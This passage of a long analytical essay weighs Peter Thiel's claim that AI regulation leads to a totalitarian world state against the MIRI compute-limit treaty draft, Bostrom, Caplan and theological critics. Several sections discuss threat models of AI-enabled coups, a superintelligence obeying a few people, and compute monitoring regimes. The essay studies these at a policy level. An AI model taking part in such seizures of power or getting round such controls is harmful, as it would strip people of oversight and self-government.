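The MIRI authors accept that control has to be global, while Amodei is asking for rules that apply only in the United States. Thiel could reply that national rules won't stay national. If American companies slow down and foreign ones don't, supporters of the rules will have a strong reason to extend them abroad, and the employees' letter already points in that direction. That seems right about what supporters will ask for, but it doesn't settle how much power an international agreement would need.

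### Whom the inspectors would watch

Nick Bostrom, one of the people Thiel called "legionnaires of the Antichrist", is a respectable source for Thiel's fear of a government that logs every keystroke. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (less so). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would want to destroy a city, and threats of punishment would not deter them all, so the authorities would have to catch them beforehand.

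To show what that might take, Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would come to less than 1% of world output. Thiel ought to be even more worried by Bostrom's argument that states might have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, because nobody could build it in the days after a black ball appeared. Bostrom admits that merely having the system on standby would make oppression more likely.

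But he does not recommend that anyone build it. He treats whether a black ball exists as an open question and declines to judge whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the dangers. He warns that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He is also not trying to stop science, and argues that the two measures together would make it safe to continue developing technology even in a vulnerable world.

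Bostrom's argument for watching everyone also applies mainly to weapons that one person could make at home. When the danger comes from a handful of states, he thinks they need a way to enforce agreements with one another, and he doubts that closer surveillance of their own citizens would help much. Frontier AI still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so for now it is much more like a uranium plant than a weapon someone could make at home.

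The MIRI draft depends on this. It would control AI by counting floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, so the treaty would hardly affect an ordinary person with a laptop. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

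Scher and colleagues want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better methods can substitute for more chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. Governments would check on these researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The ban would seriously restrict scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea.

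Scher and colleagues think it is necessary to stop the research before people can train dangerous systems on home computers. The number of operations required to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and eventually a home computer could train a dangerous system. Governments would then face the choice Thiel describes, between watching everyone and giving up control. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable and might not be possible.

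Thiel's surveillance premise is therefore false of this treaty as written, but it could become true if some research continued despite the ban. That is a good reason to distrust the treaty, but it is also an argument for acting early, because a government that first tried to control AI after the methods had become cheap would have to watch many more people.

### Whether such a power would last

The most careful case for Thiel's claim about permanence is "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. So the danger that Thiel calls neglected had its own chapter in a standard book on catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, also cites Caplan on its page *Risks of stable totalitarianism* and treats the problem as one worth working on.

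Caplan thinks totalitarian rule ended in Russia and China because of succession rather than poor performance, since Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved. Later leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but then it would fall behind and become easy to overthrow. A world government would have no rival to learn from or fear, so it could stagnate indefinitely. Caplan even thinks stagnation would help it survive, because forbidding all change is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous.

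He also anticipated the route that Thiel describes. He writes that one "particularly scary scenario" is that "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government". His example is environmentalism. A global environmental agency with enough power to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and could grow into a political union.

Caplan's views on technology give Thiel's argument less support. He doubts that better surveillance would make tyranny last longer, because the real threat to such regimes came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worries more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics, and about life extension, since Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had never aged. The last worry is awkward for Thiel, who told Douthat that he wanted more radical transformation of the human body than medicine now offers.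 Caplan would leave such technologies to individuals and keep a close watch on what governments do with them.

Caplan, unlike Thiel, gives probabilities. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last for a thousand or more, at 5%. His figure is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These numbers imply that he gives a single world state a chance of at most one in five, since a higher chance would push the total above 5%. He says his figures are guesses, and in a blog post for Econlib (2008) he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, thinks that even after a world government formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below half, though still high enough to worry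 about.

Going by Caplan's figures, the main question about an AI treaty is whether it would reduce the number of countries. The MIRI draft gives no sign that it would. An executive council of the United States and China would run the treaty, other powers could join the council later, and every new decision would need the agreement of all members. Two rivals could therefore block each other's decisions, which is quite different from a world state that, by Thiel's own description, has no rivals.

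Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent, and the MIRI paper draws on it. Its history suggests that fear and international inspections can coexist for a long time without leading to a world government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 members, whose nuclear facilities are checked by international inspectors. More than half a century later, its members are still separate countries, and several are bitter enemies. Bostrom similarly observes that decades under the threat of nuclear annihilation produced only limited disarmament.

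The treaty has not stopped every country from building a bomb, though, which makes it a less reassuring precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built bombs, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues say that even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence. Under their draft, members would deny AI chips to countries that stay out, and could go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project that threatened to succeed. A small country could not escape the rules by refusing to join. In this respect the draft resembles the order Thiel fears, although it covers only one technology. An agreement as loose as the nuclear one might fail to stop superintelligence, and one strict enough to stop it would need more coercion than arms control has usually involved.

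It might also last for decades. It is meant to remain until researchers have a long record of success in making AI pursue human interests. Existing AI would stay in use, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. These allowances would do little to reassure Thiel, who sees AI as the only way out of stagnation.

### Tyranny without a treaty

Yudkowsky's public reply to the San Francisco lectures did not address any of this. In the statement quoted in Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), he said that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief. His MIRI colleagues Scher and others do answer the political argument. They concede that governments could abuse their proposed treaty, since it would centralise AI facilities and track researchers, and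 they propose narrow powers and open procedures to limit the abuse. But they think the present course carries a far greater risk of tyranny, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. Caplan's history helps explain why it is serious. Past dictators needed officials, soldiers and successors, any of whom could lose faith. A ruler with AI systems to do these people's work would need far fewer of them. Douthat told Thiel that a lasting world tyranny would probably need AI to run it.

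Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in his chapter that modern communications made it very unlikely that anyone could keep the breakthrough to themselves for long enough. The six-month gap that MIRI estimates between American and Chinese companies gives his view some support, but six months might be enough if AI had begun to improve itself quickly.

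Thiel's comparison is incomplete because he considers how much tyranny a treaty might bring but says little about how much might arise without one.

### What the argument needs

Lonsdale defends the Antichrist as a model for building intuition. He compares using it to learning a complicated game, where a player starts with a simple idea of good strategy, finds out where it goes wrong and improves it. This is a reasonable defence of talking about the Antichrist at all, but a player improves by losing games, and Thiel's model needs some equivalent. Stating probabilities would be a start, because people would then have to say how much new evidence had changed their minds.

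Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty cuts the risk of human extinction from 10% to 4% but raises the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the treaty is well worth having, because it removes six percentage points of one risk and adds two of the other. It remains worth having as long as tyranny is less than three times as bad as extinction.

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though he doesn't say by how much. Thiel's usual reason for ranking a totalitarian world state among the worst dangers is that nobody could reverse it, but extinction is irreversible too.

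The result also changes quickly with the inputs. If the treaty reduces the risk of extinction only to 8%, it breaks even when extinction and tyranny are equally bad. If it created a single world state, Caplan's estimates would suggest that the risk of tyranny would rise by nearly 25 percentage points over a thousand years. Reducing the risk of extinction by six points would then be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than about a quarter as bad as extinction. A tyranny might not even achieve that reduction. Caplan notes that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news, as when Stalin ignored the evidence that Hitler was about to invade. The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues against Bostrom that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk.

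Caplan accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He advises suspicion of drastic remedies because many past problems turned out to be less intolerable than people thought. Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI is another such problem, and a general warning about world government cannot settle their disagreement.

Thiel appears to give no probabilities for any of this. Reason's account of more than seven hours of his lectures includes none, and Thiel had already declined to tell Cowen what to measure. Among his opponents, Scher and colleagues cite a figure of around 10% for extinction and note that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. They give no figure for the tyranny that their own treaty might bring, saying only that the risk is lower than on the present course.

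## What have theologians and political critics answered?

Thiel's forecast doesn't depend on the Bible, but he claims the Bible supports it. Most theologians who have answered him think he misreads the Bible, and several object just as much to his politics or his hopes for technology. His political critics have mainly asked whose interests his argument serves.

### The restrainer and its uses

The dispute over the katechon, or restrainer, starts from a few lines in 2 Thessalonians 2. In them, a "lawless one" will sit in God's temple, but he can appear only once the restrainer is gone. Christ returns to defeat this enemy, so delaying the enemy also delays Christ's return. A Christian therefore has reason both to be grateful for the restrainer and to wish it gone.

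*The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) traces how later readers interpreted the restrainer. Tertullian and other early Christian writers identified it with the Roman Empire, and medieval thinkers identified it with the Holy Roman Empire. Carl Schmitt broadened the idea to mean a state or statesman who holds off chaos. He called Tomáš Masaryk, the Czechoslovak president, a restrainer for keeping his country in the liberal West and out of communism. After the Second World War, Schmitt hoped that several large blocs, each under a dominant power, would balance one another and prevent the world from uniting.

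Wolfgang Palaver, an Austrian Catholic theologian and lifelong peace activist, studied this part of Schmitt's thought in order to refute it. According to Reader Supported News, Thiel heard him lecture on it at Stanford in 1996 and hurried over to introduce himself. Palaver had argued that Schmitt's greatest failure was to take Hitler for a katechon. In August 2025, he hosted a private rehearsal of the San Francisco lectures at the University of Innsbruck, hoping Thiel would reconsider.

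In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), Palaver credits Thiel with seeing what Schmitt missed, that the katechon, or restrainer, can turn into the Antichrist. But he finds Thiel "still too much focused on the katechon". Palaver takes from Girard a distinction between the sacred, the order people create by uniting against a scapegoat, and the holy, which comes from a nonviolent God. He places the katechon with the sacred because it uses some violence to prevent more. He argues that societies may need such a power, but that Christians should not treat it as holy. He cites Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazis executed, who wrote that the restrainer is "not God" and "not without guilt". He also quotes a sentence, missing from the English edition of one of Girard's books, in which Girard credits the delay of the apocalypse perhaps above all to individuals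 who renounce violence.

Palaver objects both to Thiel's reading of scripture and to the politics that follows from it. He fears that Christians will look for an empire to protect them, and his recent example is Russia. In March 2024 a council under Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, declared the war on Ukraine holy and called Russia a katechon against globalism and a satanic West. Thiel had named America as the natural candidate for that role, and the biblical text gives no basis for choosing between the two countries.

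The text also provides little basis for a theory of history. Palaver doubts that Paul wrote it. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II* defends Paul's authorship, but by arguing that the letter is early and primitive, and adds that Paul never returned to the theme.

Thiel treats the promise of "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan, but Palaver points out that a katechon promises security too, so Thiel needs another way to tell a protector from a deceiver. Paul's enemy is also lawless, whereas Thiel's represents "an excess of law", according to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*. Thiel could answer that a ruler who puts himself above God and every rival is lawless no matter how many regulations he issues. That answer would fit a world dictator well enough, but not campaigners who want rules that bind governments too.

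### Technology as the restrainer

The most useful sympathetic account is Mulgrave's (2026) *Catholic Herald* essay, *Peter Thiel’s katechon theology*. Mulgrave reconstructs how progress would prevent a world state, a step that Thiel tends to leave out. On his reading, Thiel believes that people always want to concentrate all power in one place, but that new technology keeps creating new kinds of power and so maintains several centres of it. If people become afraid of technology and stop producing it, those centres are not renewed and power ends up in a single government. Each age therefore needs its own katechon, which in our age is technological progress.

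Mulgrave calls this a broad view of technology but not a silly one. He also notes wryly that Thiel wants a world of many powers kept stable by Western dominance. He suspects an old Anglo-American habit of calling something an empire only when continental Europeans run it.

The argument depends on new technology spreading power more often than it concentrates it. That is plausible for the printing press but much less obvious for AI, which the MIRI authors fear could leave a handful of people in control of everyone else. Mulgrave allows that nineteenth-century Romantic nationalism might count as a "technology" in Thiel's sense. If the term is that broad, almost anything that kept the world divided would confirm the theory.

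The Catholic theologian Douglas Farrow objects to the whole idea in *Corrupting the Katechon*. He grants that Thiel and Wolfe are right to see danger in Bacon's scientific island and right that fear of experiment is no solution. He agrees that people should innovate with prudence, but asks whose prudence they are supposed to trust.

Farrow's objection from scripture is that "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is a false dilemma. The Christian cannot answer "neither", as Thiel and Wolfe do, because in the Bible the two come together: "Armageddon is Antichrist's doing and Antichrist's fate." Thiel has come close to saying this himself. In an unpublicised Paris lecture in 2023, which Reader Supported News reconstructs from people who were there, he predicted that after decades of pent-up energy, a world state would end in an explosion of violence that destroyed civilisation. If he is right, a world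 government wouldn't deliver the safety it promised, which is a better argument against it than the dilemma. Thiel could reply that he uses both words as shorthand for political dangers. But as Farrow puts it, "Deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian," so Thiel could not then claim the Bible's support.

Farrow also objects to salvation through technology. He complains that Thiel and Wolfe show no interest in Jesus and rely on the entrepreneur to hold back evil, while Silicon Valley promises to make death optional. His political objection is that Thiel would help one dominant power, America, restrain another, China, at the risk of making America more like China. He thinks the lust for power itself needs restraining, and companies that collect everyone's data may have it too.

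Leonardo de Chirico, an evangelical Protestant, makes a mainly political complaint in *The Antichrist? Don't ask tech boss Peter Thiel* (2026). He describes Thiel as the would-be thinker of a movement that mixes the end times with "post-democratic and plutocratic" ideas. He says Thiel wants the people who control technology to stop the Antichrist by setting up an order based on the law of the strongest. Thiel hasn't put it that way, and he and Wolfe rejected a sea full of lawless pirates as well as the world government. But they never described the order they would prefer, so critics have to guess.

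Some of Thiel's critics regard his ideas as a Protestant product, which makes an evangelical's view of them useful. *Antychryst Petera Thiela, czyli nowe szaty apokaliptyki protestantów z USA* (2026), an article on the Polish Catholic site PCh24.pl, reports that David Gibson, writing in *The Verge*, considers them essentially typical American Protestant apocalypticism. Thiel's appeal to Nashville as a Protestant capital fits that description. Judging by his title, De Chirico would prefer that Protestants look elsewhere for guidance.

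### The reception in Rome

Before Thiel's lectures in March 2026, Italian media reported that he would give them at the Angelicum, the Dominican university where Pope Leo wrote his doctoral thesis in canon law. The Angelicum denied that it was organising or hosting them, according to the Associated Press. An announcement named the organisers as the Vincenzo Gioberti cultural association, which is Italian, and the Cluny Institute at the Catholic University of America. The Catholic University of America, which had hosted Thiel for a talk on Girard in 2023, then denied sponsoring the event and called Cluny an independent initiative that it had incubated. Both universities distanced themselves from the event, but their statements didn't address Thiel's argument.

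Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who has advised two popes on technology, did address it. Bove (2026), in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, quotes him calling Thiel "above all a political theologian" who radicalises Western values such as individuality and competition. In Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister summarises a longer essay in which Benanti argues that institutions that buy Palantir's software also tacitly accept Thiel's view that society is a mass of imitators who cannot govern themselves.

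The point about Palantir is serious, but a health service might buy software without accepting any theory of human nature. According to Magister's summary, Thiel also looks for salvation in "a despotic world government", the opposite of what he has been telling audiences. The closest support for that claim is the *pax Americana* that Thiel suggested, and then doubted, in *The Straussian Moment*.

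A writer in *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, accused Thiel of wanting an elite "superplutocracy" to replace democracy and protect humanity from the Antichrist. The writer also claimed that Thiel's Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress", Bove reports. The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro, an official in the Vatican's culture and education department, made a similar charge more carefully. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, Spadaro (2026) sums up the logic he found in the lectures: "Whoever slows things down is preparing the ground for the Antichrist."

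In his recorded San Francisco remarks, Thiel used "legionnaires" to mean people who argue for world government to stop science, which is a much smaller group. But some evidence supports Spadaro. One of the examples of submission to "peace and safety" that Thiel gave Douthat was other countries' deference to the American drug regulator. If that counts as a step towards the Antichrist, almost any safety rule would seem to count too.

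Spadaro also reports that Thiel, in Rome, called an "unjust peace" the greatest risk, rather than total war or a world government. By this he meant an order for which people give up their freedom. Thiel gave a low probability to global war, a minority share to a just peace and a majority to an unjust one. Spadaro doesn't give the figures, but even these rough probabilities are more than Thiel had offered Cowen. The claim about an unjust peace is weaker than the one Thiel made elsewhere, because several rival states could keep such a peace among themselves, and people living under it could still hope to overthrow it.

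Spadaro accepts that peace can hide injustice and that technology could become a means of total control. He admires Thiel's refusal to reduce Christianity to good citizenship. But he thinks Thiel leaves out Christ as a living presence, the Church, prayer and, above all, the poor. He also thinks Thiel's remedies would bring on the disaster Thiel fears, because faster technological development and fiercer competition among states make shared dangers harder to control.

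Some Catholics thought the response to Thiel had been too harsh. Appia Institute's *Peter Thiel & Co.'s Need for Theology* (2026) calls the criticism theologically relevant but "existentially misguided and ill-timed", and argues that Catholics should have been open to talking with him. The institute also published a correction on Benedict XVI, whom Thiel claims as an ally, saying that Benedict was anxious about the end of an era in the Catholic Church, not the end of the world. Thiel has some evidence for his reading, since Il Foglio records that Benedict quoted a passage from Kant about the Antichrist in an encyclical. But in that passage Kant was worried about people rejecting Christianity, which is closer to the institute's reading than to Thiel's.

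### Pope Leo's alternative

The theologian Massimo Faggioli considers *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo's encyclical of May 2026, the best answer to Thiel. In *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Faggioli (2026) quotes the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who described the encyclical's subject as human dignity and how AI "uplifts that dignity or how it might impair it". Faggioli thinks AI threatens democracy and the idea of politics as a human activity.

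In July the Vatican hosted a meeting, inspired by the encyclical, of more than 200 researchers and public figures. It ended with a group of Nobel laureates signing a declaration on peace in the age of AI and nuclear weapons. The next day, in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI. Together these events illustrate Thiel's scenario well, because they combine appeals to peace and the nuclear threat with a call for global governance. But laureates cannot bind a government, and Faggioli notes that Catholic observers disagree about whether China is sincere.

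Recent popes have wanted stronger bonds between nations, but not a single state. Palaver cites Paul VI, who asked for peace and humility among nations at the United Nations in 1965, and Francis, who compared the order he hoped for to a polyhedron, a solid with many faces, in which peoples come together and keep their own character. In a December 2025 speech that Bove quotes, Leo called on people to "pause and reflect" on what AI might do to children and to direct it towards the common good. Thiel can argue that this kind of cooperation tends to turn into government, but that would be a prediction about where the popes' proposals might lead, and he would need more evidence for it than their use of the word "peace".

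### The charge of self-interest

In a *Fortune* article, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) calls the Antichrist of Thiel's lectures a composite of "everyone who would constrain his portfolio". Palantir benefits from little oversight of surveillance, and the AI companies close to Thiel benefit from light regulation. Lichtenberg still thinks the theology may be sincere. Spadaro adds that a world of rival states is an ideal market for anyone selling intelligence systems.

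That interest is a good reason to check the claims that rest on Thiel's word, but it doesn't refute them. Thiel's interests also conflict, because a government that watched everybody would presumably need to buy a lot of software. He incorporated Palantir in 2003, a year before he presented the paper in which he first wrote about the Antichrist, so he might have fitted the theory to the business, but he might also have built the business because he already had these fears.

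Cesarale and Pasquinelli's critique shows the risk of judging an argument by motive alone. They treat Thiel's theology as a cover for selling private intelligence services, and argue that the Antichrist really stands for China. They also say that his San Francisco lectures went unrecorded and that nobody needs to recover what he said in them. But recordings exist, and on them, according to Particle.news, Thiel called Xi Jinping an unlikely Antichrist. Thiel makes the same mistake when he explains Obama's and Leo's worries about AI by what they stand to gain.

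Smiley, writing about the Nashville lectures in December 2026, argued that Thiel had made a case for himself as the Antichrist, since he has the wealth, the influence and the technology to help a state watch its citizens. But Thiel lacks the mass appeal that his own theory requires of the Antichrist. He had denied the charge to Douthat, and he did not answer questions for the article that Reader Supported News carried. In a quotation in that article, however, he concedes part of the point, saying that someone who dwells too much on Armageddon may be "secretly pushing the agenda of the Antichrist".

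### Scholarship and scapegoats

Critics who call Thiel a poor scholar have some specific evidence. Farrow shows that Thiel and Wolfe embellished Bacon, who wrote only that the islander Joabin was a Jew and circumcised. They added that people discovered this in scandalous circumstances, which reminds Farrow of an episode in Solovyov's tale. Michaelson, in *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, takes the San Francisco lectures as proof that billionaires don't make great theologians. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, reports in *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern* that his rehearsal before about twenty theologians at Innsbruck also went badly. Such errors weaken Thiel's claim to speak for a Christian tradition, but they have no bearing on whether frightened voters would accept a world government.

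Lichtenberg also argues that the theory closes debate. If the people who regulate AI serve the Antichrist, he says, nobody can discuss any version of regulation in good faith. Thiel's narrower wording leaves room for a national safety law, at least in principle. But Thiel named living people, and a listener who believes that Yudkowsky is a legionnaire of the Antichrist has little reason to read the treaty that Yudkowsky's institute drafted.

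Girard's followers have a particular reason to dislike Thiel's talk of "legionnaires of the Antichrist", because it resembles scapegoating. Thiel would presumably say that these people really are helping to build a world state, but scapegoating, in Girard's theory, depends on a sincere belief in the victim's guilt. Palaver sees the same danger in criticism of Thiel. When a reporter pressed Palaver about Palantir, he kept returning to the condition of Thiel's soul and seemed worried that she was making a scapegoat of Thiel.
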